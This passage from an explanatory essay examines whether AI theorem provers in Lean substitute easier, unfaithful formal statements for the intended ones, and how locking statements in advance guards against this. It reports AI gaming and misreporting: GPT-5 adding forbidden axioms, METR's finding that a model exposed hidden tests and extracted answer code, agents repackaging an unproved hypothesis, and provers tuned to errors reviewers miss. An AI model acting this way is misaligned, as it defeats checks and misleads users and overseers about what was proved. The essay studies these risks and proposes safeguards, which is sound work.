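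Bastounis and colleagues make a different objection in a paper from October 6, 2026. They say the Lean proof follows a different argument from the written one, so it can't confirm that the written argument is correct, and they give two examples of bounds that don't match. They don't dispute the theorem or claim that the Lean file misstates it.

One of these appears in a step showing that two solutions must be identical. The step limits the effect of pressure within a region of size *R*. Write *B* for a measure of how large the difference between the two solutions is in that region, and *A* for a measure of how steeply the difference varies. *C* is a constant, which need not be the same in both versions. The written proof gives this upper limit:

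(*C*/*R*) × [(*B* + 1)*B*^(1/2) + *R*^(−3/4)*B*^(3/4)]

The Lean proof gives another:

*C* × [(*B*^(1/2) + 1)(*A*/*R* + 1/*R*²) + *R*^(−7/4)*B*^(3/4)]

The final terms agree, but the Lean version also depends on *A*, and the written limit doesn't follow from it. The written argument reaches its limit using a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about the same operation.

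The theorem is still verified despite this mismatch, because the bound is an intermediate result and Lean has checked that the final theorem follows from the version in the file. The written bound may still be true, but Lean hasn't checked it, which matters to a mathematician who wants to learn the method from the paper or use the bound elsewhere.

Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness. That is fair for the theorem as formally stated, but not for every step of the 166-page manuscript. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, still describes the result as a proposed resolution. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to Bastounis and colleagues.

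Their explanation for the mismatch resembles the argument about convenient formalizations. An AI translating a written proof into Lean keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. If a written step is wrong or hard to formalize, the AI does better by using a different one. Here the theorem stays fixed, and only the proof differs from the written version.

### Telling selection from honest error

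Suppose an audit finds that 30 percent of a system's certificates are for unfaithful statements. The formalizer may have mistranslated 30 percent of the questions, and proof search left that share unchanged. Or it may have mistranslated only 10 percent, and proof search raised the share to 30 percent. An audit of certificates alone can't distinguish these cases.

Checking the unproved statements as well helps, but the effect may still not show up in a comparison of error rates. In the invented example below, a formalizer has written 1,000 statements. A statement is "weaker" if it follows from the faithful version but doesn't imply it.

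| Statement | Proved | Not proved |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 280 | 420 |
| Unfaithful because it is weaker | 90 | 10 |
| Unfaithful in another way | 30 | 170 |

The unfaithful share is 30 percent among both the proved and the unproved statements. But weaker claims make up 75 percent of the errors in the proved statements and only 6 percent in the unproved ones. If proof search had no influence on which unfaithful statements were proved, these two percentages would be about the same. The difference shows that proof search selects for weaker claims.

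Formalizers also write weak statements when nobody asks for a proof, so looking at the proved errors alone would not be enough. Zhang and colleagues told their systems to write only the statement. Many of the errors by the systems without tools were still tautologies, statements with `True` in place of a claim, or theorems with contradictory hypotheses. A prover could prove any of these, though the systems gained nothing by writing statements that were easy to prove.

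A difference between the columns also doesn't show whether a model aims for easy statements. Some difference is unavoidable, because false statements can't be proved. To find out, one would have to compare the unfiltered statements the model writes for the same questions when it must supply a proof and when it needn't.

No published audit has reported the full comparison between proved and unproved errors, but several contain parts of it. Zhang and colleagues released human verdicts on the agent's rejected statements but didn't try to prove the statements. Two errors they describe in detail produced false statements, which a proof search would not have proved. One is the false theorem about matrices. The other is in a theorem about when a function has a logarithm, where a condition the theorem needs was replaced by one that always holds. The resulting statement claims that any function that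 is never zero has a logarithm, which is false for *g*(*z*) = *z* on the complex plane without 0.

Meek and colleagues asked the judge about both directions of implication, which is necessary to identify weaker claims. But their totals combine weaker statements with those wrong in other ways, and the three projects had almost no unproved statements to compare with the proved ones.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of a milder filter, the requirement that a statement compile. When GPT-5.2 could see Lean's error messages and try again, the number of its statements that compiled rose from 54 to 203. The judges accepted 127 of these, up from 45, but the accepted share fell from 83 to 63 percent. Across all runs with error messages, the judges accepted 83 percent of the statements that took one or two steps and 11.5 percent of those that took 19 to 24. Repeated repairs may have damaged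 the meaning, but the statements that needed more repairs were probably also harder to translate.

The closest published evidence about proof search comes from Lin and colleagues, who found that with the three open-weight formalizers, a larger share of the proved statements was unfaithful on harder problem sets. The figures for each set help separate the effect of weaker translation from that of weaker proving. MATH-500 is the easiest set, and the AIME problems come from a difficult American competition for high school students. The last column is the second divided by the first.

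| Problem set | Statements proved | Statements flagged | Flagged share of proved statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 50.8% | 4.7% | 9% |
| AMC 2023 | 38.4% | 4.7% | 12% |
| AIME 2024 | 23.9% | 11.7% | 49% |
| AIME 2025 | 20.3% | 12.2% | 60% |
| AIME 2026 | 14.3% | 5.2% | 36% |

On the 2026 problems, which are the most informative, the test flagged about the same share of all statements as on MATH-500, but four times the share of proved statements. Almost all of that increase comes from the prover's failure to prove unflagged statements, as we would expect if proof search filtered out faithful statements that are too hard. On the 2024 and 2025 problems, the formalizers also produced more faulty statements, so both explanations probably apply.

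The evidence is limited because each AIME set has only 30 problems. Some of the unproved statements may also be mistranslations that made the theorem false, in which case proof search removed errors as well as faithful statements. Someone would have to read the unproved statements to find out.

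## Whether the risk grows as provers become more capable

A stronger prover can prove more faithful statements, so it has less need to substitute easier ones. But it can also find more ways to restate a question, and people will give it harder questions. Greater capability probably reduces the risk on any one question. Across all the questions people assign, the risk could rise or fall, and no published experiment appears to have tracked it from one generation of models to the next.

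### Why the risk might grow

A weak model that can't prove a theorem can do little except assume the conclusion or replace the statement with `True`, and a careful reader will notice either one. A stronger model is good enough at mathematics to find a related statement that looks right and that it can prove.

Erdős problem 138 shows how close an easier statement can be to the intended one. It concerns the van der Waerden number *W*(*k*), the smallest *N* for which every coloring of the numbers 1 to *N* in two colors contains *k* equally spaced numbers of the same color. In the version Adamczewski and Bloom chose for their benchmark, the claim is that *W*(*k*) eventually outgrows 2ᵏ, 3ᵏ and every other fixed number raised to the power *k*. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved a weaker claim in Lean, that *W*(*k*)/2ᵏ tends to infinity. This settles the comparison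 with 2ᵏ but not with 3ᵏ. The paper labels the result as a variant, but if a system wrote its own statement and offered this theorem as proof that the numbers "grow faster than exponentially", many readers would probably accept it.

A stronger model may also be better at predicting what a reviewer will miss. Suppose 34 percent of a system's certificates are faithful, and a judge classifies 85.8 percent of statements correctly, as the best model in the *ReForm* tests did. If the judge is equally accurate on faithful and unfaithful statements, the faithful share of what it accepts rises to 76 percent. If the prover has learned to make only the changes that the judge misses, the share falls to 31 percent, because the judge accepts every unfaithful statement and still rejects some faithful ones.

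Reviewers will also have more to read. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results with Lean proofs (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In October, it released 722 manuscripts after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. The prompt stated that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution," which gives a model little encouragement to report failure.

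The move to harder problems may matter more than any of this. Moalla and colleagues built a simple program that lets a model edit a Lean file, see the errors and keep trying. GPT-5.5 used it to prove 670 of 672 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol used it to settle 8 of 236 open problems. People have less reason to assign Putnam problems to a prover that can do nearly all of them, so a lot of its work may stay near the limit of its ability.

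A model may also find an argument that would take too much work to formalize. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance problem, which an OpenAI model resolved with an 18-page written proof. A later formalization took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library lacked. A prover could avoid most of that work by adding the deep result as a hypothesis, much as Aristotle's file for Grechuk assumed two properties without proof.

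### Why the risk might shrink

The simplest reply is that a prover with a proof of the faithful statement gains little from proving a different one. A two-stage experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which GPT-5 often fabricated axioms, offers some support. They found such axioms in 88 puzzles. In 73 of these, GPT-5 fabricated axioms in some runs but not in others, and the runs with fabrication took more attempts on average (2.06 against 1.31). This suggests that GPT-5 tended to fabricate after an honest attempt had failed. A stronger prover would fail less often on the same puzzles.

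A similar effect appeared in mathematics in January 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that Kevin Barreto announced Aristotle's Lean proof of the problem, based on an informal argument from GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem's wording was vague, and participants on Bloom's website agreed that the proof was only a partial result. Later that month, they considered the problem fully resolved by AI, so the systems could prove more than the easier reading.

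Stronger models also make fewer accidental mistakes in translation, as the textbook tests by Zhang and colleagues and the two-answer test by Lin and colleagues suggested. The same abilities help them find other people's mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 papers from a leading journal. People wrote and reviewed the formal statements, and then Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audited them. The models found formalization mistakes for 11 of the papers. For another 7, they found that the paper itself had omitted an assumption, usually trivial, without which the theorem was false.

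Models don't always recognize a bad statement, particularly one they wrote. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize statistical learning theory, describes three faulty statements that an AI agent missed in several rounds of its own review. The agent kept reporting that its proofs were unfinished and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person found counterexamples. A stronger prover might have found the counterexamples itself. Moalla and colleagues' system found several faulty statements in Formal Conjectures by disproving them, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a hypothesis and had a short disproof.

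If the original claim is false and the system must return a proof, it can succeed only by proving an unfaithful formal statement, however capable the prover is.

### Both cases in one formula

The selection formula, *qf* / (*qf* + (1 − *q*)*u*), shows how both cases can be right. Here *q* is the share of candidates that are faithful, and *f* and *u* are the chances of proving a faithful and an unfaithful candidate. All the values below are invented, and the first row repeats the earlier hard problem.

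| Case | *q* | *f* | *u* | Faithful share of certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker prover | 90% | 2% | 30% | 37.5% |
| Stronger prover | 90% | 50% | 95% | 83% |
| Stronger prover that considers more readings | 50% | 50% | 95% | 34% |
| Stronger prover with a harder question | 90% | 2% | 95% | 16% |

The stronger prover more than doubles the faithful share if *q* stays at 90 percent, but the gain disappears if the wider search over readings lowers *q* to about 53 percent.

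In the last row, the question is so much harder that the stronger prover proves faithful statements no more often than the weaker one did on the original question. It is still better at proving unfaithful statements, so its certificates are less trustworthy than the weaker prover's. This could happen even if the model's honesty and the quality of its translations stayed the same.

No prover can prove a false statement, so *u* could not exceed 30 percent in the earlier example, where seven errors in ten made the theorem false. It could rise to 95 percent if the stronger model's errors mostly produced true statements, or if the system also accepted disproofs. If *u* stayed at 30 percent while *f* rose to 50 percent, the faithful share would be 94 percent.

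If a prover could settle every statement, by proof or disproof, *f* and *u* would both equal 1, and the faithful share would equal *q*. Proof search would no longer favor unfaithful statements, but it wouldn't remove any either, so the faithful share would depend entirely on who wrote the candidates and how.

The formula assumes that the system picks candidates at random. A better system would try the faithful statement first and consider other readings only if that proof failed. If it kept trying other readings until it had a certificate, its faithful share would equal *f*, which is 50 percent for the stronger prover on the original question and 2 percent on the harder one. Trying the faithful statement first therefore helps little on the harder question, because the prover almost always fails to prove it.

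### Results on locked statements

When people fix the formal statements in advance, a prover can't search through interpretations of a problem for one that is easy to prove. Benchmarks with fixed statements therefore show what happens when provers become more capable without gaining more freedom to choose the statement.

*Formal Conjectures* includes a fixed set of 100 statements that are mostly known results. An audit found at least 14 of them unfaithful, but only 3 weakened the intended claim. Another 4 were impossible to prove as written, and the remaining 7 were at least as hard as the originals. If every prover can prove the 3 weakened statements, they make up a smaller share of a prover's successes as it proves more of the others. They would be 14 percent of the roughly 22 statements that Gemini 3.1 Pro proved in a single response, and 4 percent of the 78 that GPT-5.6 Sol proved with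 Moalla and colleagues' program.

Faulty statements can make up a large share of the open problems that even a strong prover settles. Attempts on the 236 open problems produced 8 genuine results and several disproofs of faulty statements.

Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, measures how often models can settle hard statements that they can't change. Bloom chose its 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, because a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and may prove or disprove it. In Adamczewski and Bloom's first results, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

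These scores give a rough value of *f* for important open problems, and it was very low even for the best model. They don't directly measure how often provers choose convenient formalizations, because the statements are locked. All 66 of Astra's other attempts ran out of budget without a verified proof or disproof. If Astra had been free to choose the statements, some of those attempts might have ended in an unfaithful certificate, and only 3 would have been enough to outnumber the genuine ones.

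Further attempts with larger budgets showed that *f* varies widely between problems. Astra settled problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. It settled three other conjectures in some attempts but not in others. It never settled the remaining 63, although it attempted most of them two to five times. An average success rate hides this variation. An easier statement would have helped Astra little on problem 74, but on most of the list only an easier statement could have produced a certificate.

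By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 conjectures, many of them through OpenAI's October release. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee working with Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. The 17 solutions aren't comparable with the 3 percent score, because they include work with other budgets and methods, but they suggest that *f* can rise quickly for a fixed list of problems. The list would then no longer represent the hardest questions people ask.

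Even these locked statements may contain errors. An AI pipeline wrote 18 of them, and Bloom reviewed each one. When Epoch AI announced the benchmark in September, it was seeking further expert review of those 18.

### When cheating changes the score

The nonprofit METR measures an AI model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat (METR, 2026).

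| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that exposed hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

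The result shows that a highly capable model may exploit an automatic check instead of doing the task. Cheating may be more common on long tasks. For several of them, every attempt involved cheating, so METR had no data left after discarding those attempts. A prover that can choose the formal statement might similarly choose convenient formalizations mainly for the questions it finds hardest.

But the tasks didn't involve translating mathematics, and a model that looks for hidden tests might still translate a theorem faithfully. METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. One model's high rate doesn't establish that cheating increases with capability, since models also differ in their training.

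METR's figures also suggest that proof counts should be read with caution. If a benchmark lets models write their own statements and counts every certificate as a success, a model could raise its score by proving easier theorems. The score would then overstate the model's ability most on the hardest questions.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could test whether the risk grows by giving the same questions to several generations of models from the same developer, under three conditions.

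| Condition | Who writes the formal statement | What the model must return |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | The model | A statement |
| Free | The model | A statement and a proof or disproof |
| Locked | Experts | A proof or disproof |

The locked condition would show which faithful statements each model can settle. Comparing the other two would show whether having to prove a statement changes what the model writes. For this comparison, the researchers would have to keep the statements that the model failed to prove or later abandoned.

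The most informative questions would be those on which a model fails in the locked condition but returns a certificate in the free condition. Some of these certificates may be faithful, because a model can find an equivalent statement that is easier to prove, as Mathesis did when it replaced an integral with algebra. The rest would prove convenient but unfaithful statements, as expected if the argument is right.

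As provers become more capable, they could fail on fewer statements but return unfaithful certificates for a larger share of those failures. Suppose an older model fails on 80 of 100 locked statements and, in the free condition, returns an unfaithful certificate for 10 percent of those 80 questions, or 8 in total. A newer model might fail on only 40 but return an unfaithful certificate for 30 percent of them, or 12 in total. The newer model would then mislead its users more often, even though it is a much better prover.

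The researchers would need two sets of questions. A fixed set would show how each generation of models handles the same work. A second set would get harder with each generation, so that every model settled the same share of its locked statements, say 5 percent. The second set would test the claim that the risk persists because people keep assigning harder questions. Both sets should include some false claims to see what a model does when the only honest response is a disproof or a report of failure.

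A comparison across model generations should also keep the surrounding software the same, because the effect of a software change could be mistaken for a change in the models. Moalla and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 with one proving program but better with the researchers' own, at the same budget.

Existing studies supply parts of this design. Kim and colleagues tested only two models and didn't mechanically lock the statements. *OEIS Open* ran several models on the same 492 locked statements, with a limit of $50 per attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them, and AlphaProof Nexus settled 44. *OEIS Open* did not extend the human review of those 44 to the rest. Doing so would be an easy first step. If unfaithful statements are easier to prove, they should be rarer among those that only the stronger models settled.

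The full experiment would need more questions than FrontierMath Erdős has. Distinguishing an unfaithful rate of 10 percent from one of 20 percent with reasonable confidence would take about 200 questions per condition for each model. At $300 per attempt, each condition that requires a proof would cost up to $60,000 per model. Using problems like those in *OEIS Open*, at $50 per attempt, would reduce this to $10,000, but they may be too easy to create much pressure.

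Expert reviewers would judge each statement without knowing which model wrote it, under which condition, or whether it had a proof. They would need to see every definition the statement uses, but not the model's comments or theorem names, which could influence their judgment. They would also record whether each unfaithful statement was weaker than the question, stronger, or neither.

Newer models with few detected errors might be hiding them better. METR raises the same problem about misbehavior in general. If future models showed much less of it, METR might become more concerned that they had learned to evade detection. To check, researchers could plant statements with known errors, including some that the newest model wrote to get past reviewers. The share that reviewers missed would indicate how far to trust a low error count.

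## Separating the statement's author from the prover

The locked condition in the proposed experiment is also a practical safeguard, because a prover can't swap a locked statement for an easier one. Its strength depends on who writes the statement, when they write it, and what stops the prover from changing it afterwards. The weakest design only tells the prover not to weaken the statement, while the strongest uses a statement that people wrote and checked before anyone had a proof.

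### A rule for a system that does both jobs

*AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang et al., 2026) describes an agent that translates research proofs from ordinary language into Lean. A single model writes both the theorem and its proof. The formal theorem has to state exactly what the original states, without adding assumptions or dropping conditions. Lean can't enforce this, so Jana and colleagues build it into the training reward. A reference formalization is available during training, and each statement that Lean accepts scores 0, 0.5 or 1 for faithfulness.

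| Faithfulness score | Proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete | More than 0.90 |
| 0.5 | Complete | 0.60 |
| 1 | Incomplete | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Incomplete | 0.325 |
| 0 | Complete | 0.30 |
| 0 | Incomplete | 0.15 |

An unfinished proof of a faithful statement scores higher than a finished proof of an entirely unfaithful one, which discourages the crudest substitutions. But a finished proof of a half-right statement scores 0.60, compared with 0.50 for an unfinished proof of a faithful one. A model that can't finish the faithful proof can therefore score slightly higher by altering the statement, if it can prove the altered version.

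Instructions without enforcement are even weaker. In the two-stage experiment by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5 was told to leave the file unchanged but added axioms anyway. An enforced lock would have rejected those axioms, but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations, which were already in the file when the proof stage began.

### A separate author and a frozen text

Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, use different agents to state theorems and to prove them. In their pipeline, AEGIS, one agent writes a program that solves a competitive programming problem, and a tool translates the program into Lean. A specification agent then writes a theorem about the program, for instance that its output is always correct or stays within some bound, and leaves the proof blank. The prover, EasyProver, receives the theorem only after it is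 written.

EasyProver cannot edit the theorem's statement or anything above it in the file, so it cannot make a theorem easier to prove by weakening it. It may prove either the theorem or its negation, and the Lean tool comparator checks the result for gaps and unauthorized axioms. In a sample of 2,000 theorems, with 30 minutes for each, EasyProver proved 1,054.

AEGIS also asks the specification agent for some theorems that should be false, such as a claim with a missing precondition. If EasyProver proves one of these, something has gone wrong, possibly because the specification agent wrote a weaker claim than the request called for. This checks the statement's author, which a lock doesn't do.

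Enforcing a lock on a theorem requires checking its definitions as well as its text, because a model could leave the wording unchanged and redefine a term to make the theorem trivial. *OEIS Open* guards against this by splitting each attempt across three isolated environments. The model works in one, a second compiles its proof, and a third compares the result with a trusted copy of the statement and its definitions.

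The comparison tools mostly give the same results. *OEIS Open* checked Claude Opus 4.8's solutions first with SafeVerify, which accepted 147, and then with comparator, which accepted 144. Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean versions had an unusual defect, and it accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources.

### Approval before the search

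Locking a statement preserves any mistakes already in it. In *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy*, Pegden (2026) found that early attempts to formalize research papers with AI agents often failed this way. Even with strong agents and strict Lean checks, a single unfaithful definition buried in the file often undermined every theorem the paper was supposed to establish. One early target concerned the maximum size of a family, and if the definition of such a maximum is wrong, so is every theorem that mentions it.

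Pegden's system, Trellis, settles the formal statements before the proof work starts. Agents draft the theorems and definitions, and other agents compare the drafts with the paper. A program then works out which definitions affect the meaning of the target theorems and presents those to a person for approval. The agents can't change an approved statement or definition without returning to the person.

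The person may have little to read. Trellis formalized a paper by Domagoj Bradač about Ramsey numbers in roughly two days, and the result has 12,854 lines of Lean in 156 parts. The meaning of the main theorem depends on three of them, which are the theorem's own statement and two short definitions. The Ramsey number *r*(*s*, *k*) is the smallest *n* such that every network of *n* points contains either *s* points that are all connected to each other or *k* points with no connections among them. The theorem says that for each *s* of at least 4 there is a positive constant *c* such that, for every *k* of at least 2,

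*c* × *k*^(*s*−2) / (log *k*)^(2*s*−6) ≤ *r*(*s*, *k*)

A careful reader would check the word "smallest", because Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. The convention is harmless here because Ramsey's theorem guarantees that a suitable *n* exists. Even if none did, the theorem would require a positive number to be at most 0, which no prover could prove. In a theorem giving an upper limit for *r*(*s*, *k*), the same convention could have made the claim trivial. Checking this takes some mathematical knowledge, but it takes only minutes and doesn't require reading the other 153 parts.

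*LeanMarathon* (2026) describes another system that receives its targets in advance, in a file separate from the paper it formalizes. The system proved all seven target theorems from two papers on Erdős problems.

When the target is fixed, a system that can't find a proof fails in some other way. Pegden saw agents report that they had reduced the problem to one lemma, then to another, without doing any of the essential mathematics. In one experiment, nearly every lemma in a file of several thousand lines relied on the same unproved hypothesis, which the agents renamed and repackaged for about 150 rounds. This wastes computing time and might mislead someone who reads only the progress reports, but it doesn't produce a certificate.

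### Statements older than the proof

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Mathlib contains statements of several famous theorems and conjectures, and its maintainers have checked that these match what mathematicians mean by them. If one of these statements was in the library before the search for a proof began, the prover had no influence over it.

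In August 2026, a team of Claude agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, following the argument that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor published in the 1990s. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the goal, and sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The agents wrote and proved every other statement, and they checked one another's statements. The final theorem uses 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines.

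The agents therefore chose nearly all the statements they had to prove, and they often chose easier ones. They proved several deep theorems, including one by Barry Mazur, only in the special cases that the argument needs. On the fourth day, Claude noticed that a lemma about a broad class of elliptic curves required one of the hardest results in the project, while the particular curve used in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem allowed a shortcut. Restricting the lemma to that curve is good judgment here because the final theorem is fixed, and Lean accepts it only if the narrower lemma is enough. If the lemma itself had been the problem to solve, the same restriction would have replaced it with an easier problem.

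Agents can waste days trying to prove a false intermediate statement. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and Anthropic reports that this caught several false ones early. Weak statements mainly affect people who want to reuse the work. For example, someone who takes "Mazur's theorem" from these files has to check which cases it covers. Jana and colleagues cite an expert review that found Claude good at repairing proofs but poor at designing definitions.

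The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Comparator confirmed that the final theorem matches Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, compiled the code himself. He also had an agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. It found about 100, and Buzzard saw that they only defined a tactic for convenience. This precaution is reasonable because Lean's syntax is flexible enough for a file to redefine whole numbers or basic arithmetic and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's theorem.

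The Riemann hypothesis is a harder test because there was no earlier proof to compare with. It is the conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof that he found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes as too much for any human to digest.

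The next day, people who maintain and use Lean and its library certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They worked through four criteria from a post on Buzzard's blog, which had appeared eight days before the release:

1. The formal statement is correct.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement.
4. The proof is valid.

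For the first criterion, the communities relied on Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. For the third, they wrote a small file containing this statement and importing only Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the same statement. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that this rules out someone having rewritten the conjecture as an easier one.

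Making the comparison after the proof was finished doesn't weaken it, because the statement and the experts' judgment of it both came before the proof. Neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted them to suit what Claude could prove.

The library also contains related results about a wider family of functions. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that both tools matched all five of its main theorems to their declared statements. A match does not show that a declared statement expresses the intended claim, and the communities' certificate covers only the statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

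### One locked statement, fifty tries

The invented hard problem suggests how much locking can help. The formalizer's statements are faithful 90 percent of the time, and a proof attempt succeeds 2 percent of the time on a faithful statement and 30 percent of the time on an unfaithful one. When the pipeline wrote a new statement for every attempt, only 37.5 percent of the certificates were faithful.

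Now suppose the formalizer writes one statement and the prover makes all 50 tries on it. If the statement is faithful, the chance that at least one try succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. Since nine statements in ten are faithful, the overall chance of a faithful certificate is 57 percent.

The prover starts from an unfaithful statement one time in ten. If every try at proving that statement has a 30 percent chance of succeeding, the prover is almost certain to succeed within 50 tries, so the chance of an unfaithful certificate is 10 percent. But if only three errors in ten make the theorem provable, as in the earlier example, extra tries can't help with the other seven, and the chance is 3 percent.

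| Arrangement | No certificate | Faithful certificate | Unfaithful certificate | Faithful share of certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New statement for every try | 8.5% | 34.3% | 57.2% | 37.5% |
| One locked statement, all errors provable | 32.8% | 57.2% | 10.0% | 85% |
| One locked statement, most errors false | 39.8% | 57.2% | 3.0% | 95% |

With the statement locked, an unfaithful certificate is possible only if the formalizer made a mistake in that one statement, rather than in any of up to 50. The prover also uses all its tries on a statement that is probably faithful, whereas before it often stopped early after proving a mistaken statement that was easy to prove.

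The benefit of extra tries depends on each one being independent. GPT-6 Astra's results on the Erdős conjectures suggest that they often aren't, since it settled a few of the conjectures every time and most of them never. If the prover can't prove the faithful statement, the unlocked pipeline still produces a certificate 78 percent of the time, and the locked one does so at most 10 percent of the time. All of these certificates are unfaithful in both pipelines, so locking makes them rarer but no more trustworthy.

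Locking also makes each reviewer more effective. The judge raised the faithful share of certificates from 37.5 to 78 percent without locking, and would raise it from 85 to 97 percent with locking. A human expert would have only one statement to read, and could read it before a finished proof created pressure to accept it.

### What gets past a lock

Formalizers and provers may share misunderstandings, particularly if they are built on the same model. In Pegden's run on the Ramsey paper, GPT-5.5 wrote the statements, proved them and filled all the checking roles, so the person's approval was the only independent judgment. The formalizer and prover were also closely related in the work on the OEIS conjectures. A Gemini-based agent wrote the formal statements, and Gemini models did much of the proving for AlphaProof Nexus. Human reviewers found no unfaithful statements among the 44 successes,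 so shared errors did no visible harm there. But *OEIS Open* notes that conjectures about integer sequences are relatively safe to formalize, since they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations.

The pressure to choose easy statements can also reach the formalizer if its reward depends on what the prover achieves. Ganguly and colleagues propose using AEGIS for training, although they haven't tested this. The specification agent would earn a reward when the outcome matched the request, so if a theorem was supposed to hold, the agent would earn the reward when EasyProver found a proof. Unresolved theorems would provide no training signal.

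Suppose the specification agent can write either a full statement of correctness, which EasyProver proves half the time, or a loose bound on the output, which EasyProver proves 95 percent of the time. The loose bound earns the reward nearly twice as often. AEGIS filters out trivial and vacuous claims, but a loose bound is neither. The specification agent can learn which statements EasyProver proves easily without the two communicating, so using separate agents doesn't prevent drift toward easy statements. That drift isn't inevitable, since the formalizer in Mathesis also learned from proofs without any clear loss of faithfulness.

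Repeated revision can also defeat the purpose of locking the statement. Suppose the prover cannot prove the faithful statement of the hard problem, and someone replaces the locked statement whenever a search fails. If most mistaken statements are false, each new statement has a 3 percent chance of producing an unfaithful certificate. After ten statements, the chance of at least one such certificate is 26 percent, even though each statement was locked while the prover worked on it.

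No lock can address unreported failures. *OEIS Open* notes that announcements about AI and open problems often leave out which other problems the system attempted. Readers then can't tell how hard the successes were for the system, which they need to know to apply the selection formula. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), which introduced AlphaProof Nexus, does give the total, reporting that the system solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted.

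A success rate below 3 percent is a reason to reread the solved statements. If 2 percent of the 353 statements had contained an error that made them easy, that would have been about seven statements, nearly as many as the nine that were solved.

A locked statement also leaves the prover free to choose its argument. This was the issue in the Navier–Stokes dispute, where the Lean proof differs from the written one. OpenAI has since said its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

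### What separation costs

Locking the statement stops the prover from fixing real errors in it as well as from making it easier to prove. If the formalizer has made a theorem false by mistake, a prover that isn't allowed to change the statement will use up its whole budget searching for a proof that doesn't exist.

AlphaProof Nexus can expose such mistakes without changing the locked statement. According to The Decoder, it starts from a Lean file with a gap where the proof should be. Language models edit unfinished proofs and other models rank the results, while AlphaProof works on individual steps. The system may also look for a disproof. In its OEIS runs, the theorem had the form "this truth value is equivalent to the conjecture", and the agent could set the truth value to true or false before proving the equivalence.

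A slot that the prover can edit needs its own safeguard. Otherwise, the prover could fill it with the conjecture and would only have to prove that the conjecture is equivalent to itself, much as a prover can answer "find all *x*" by repeating the equation.

A disproof is often the first sign of a faulty statement, as the maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* found when they ran AlphaProof on their collection. AlphaProof Nexus has also helped find errors in formalized statements, according to the Russian news report *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша*. A project that ignored disproofs would lose this evidence of faulty statements.

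The invented textbook problem shows how large the loss can be. In it, 60 percent of the formalizer's statements are faithful, 12 percent are trivial and 28 percent are false. With 50 tries, the prover will almost certainly prove any true statement. In the last row below, the formalizer writes a new statement only after the prover disproves the current one.

| Arrangement | No certificate | Faithful certificate | Unfaithful certificate |
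|---|---|---|---|
| New statement for every try | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| One locked statement | 28% | 60% | 12% |
| Locked, but replaced after a disproof | 0% | 83% | 17% |

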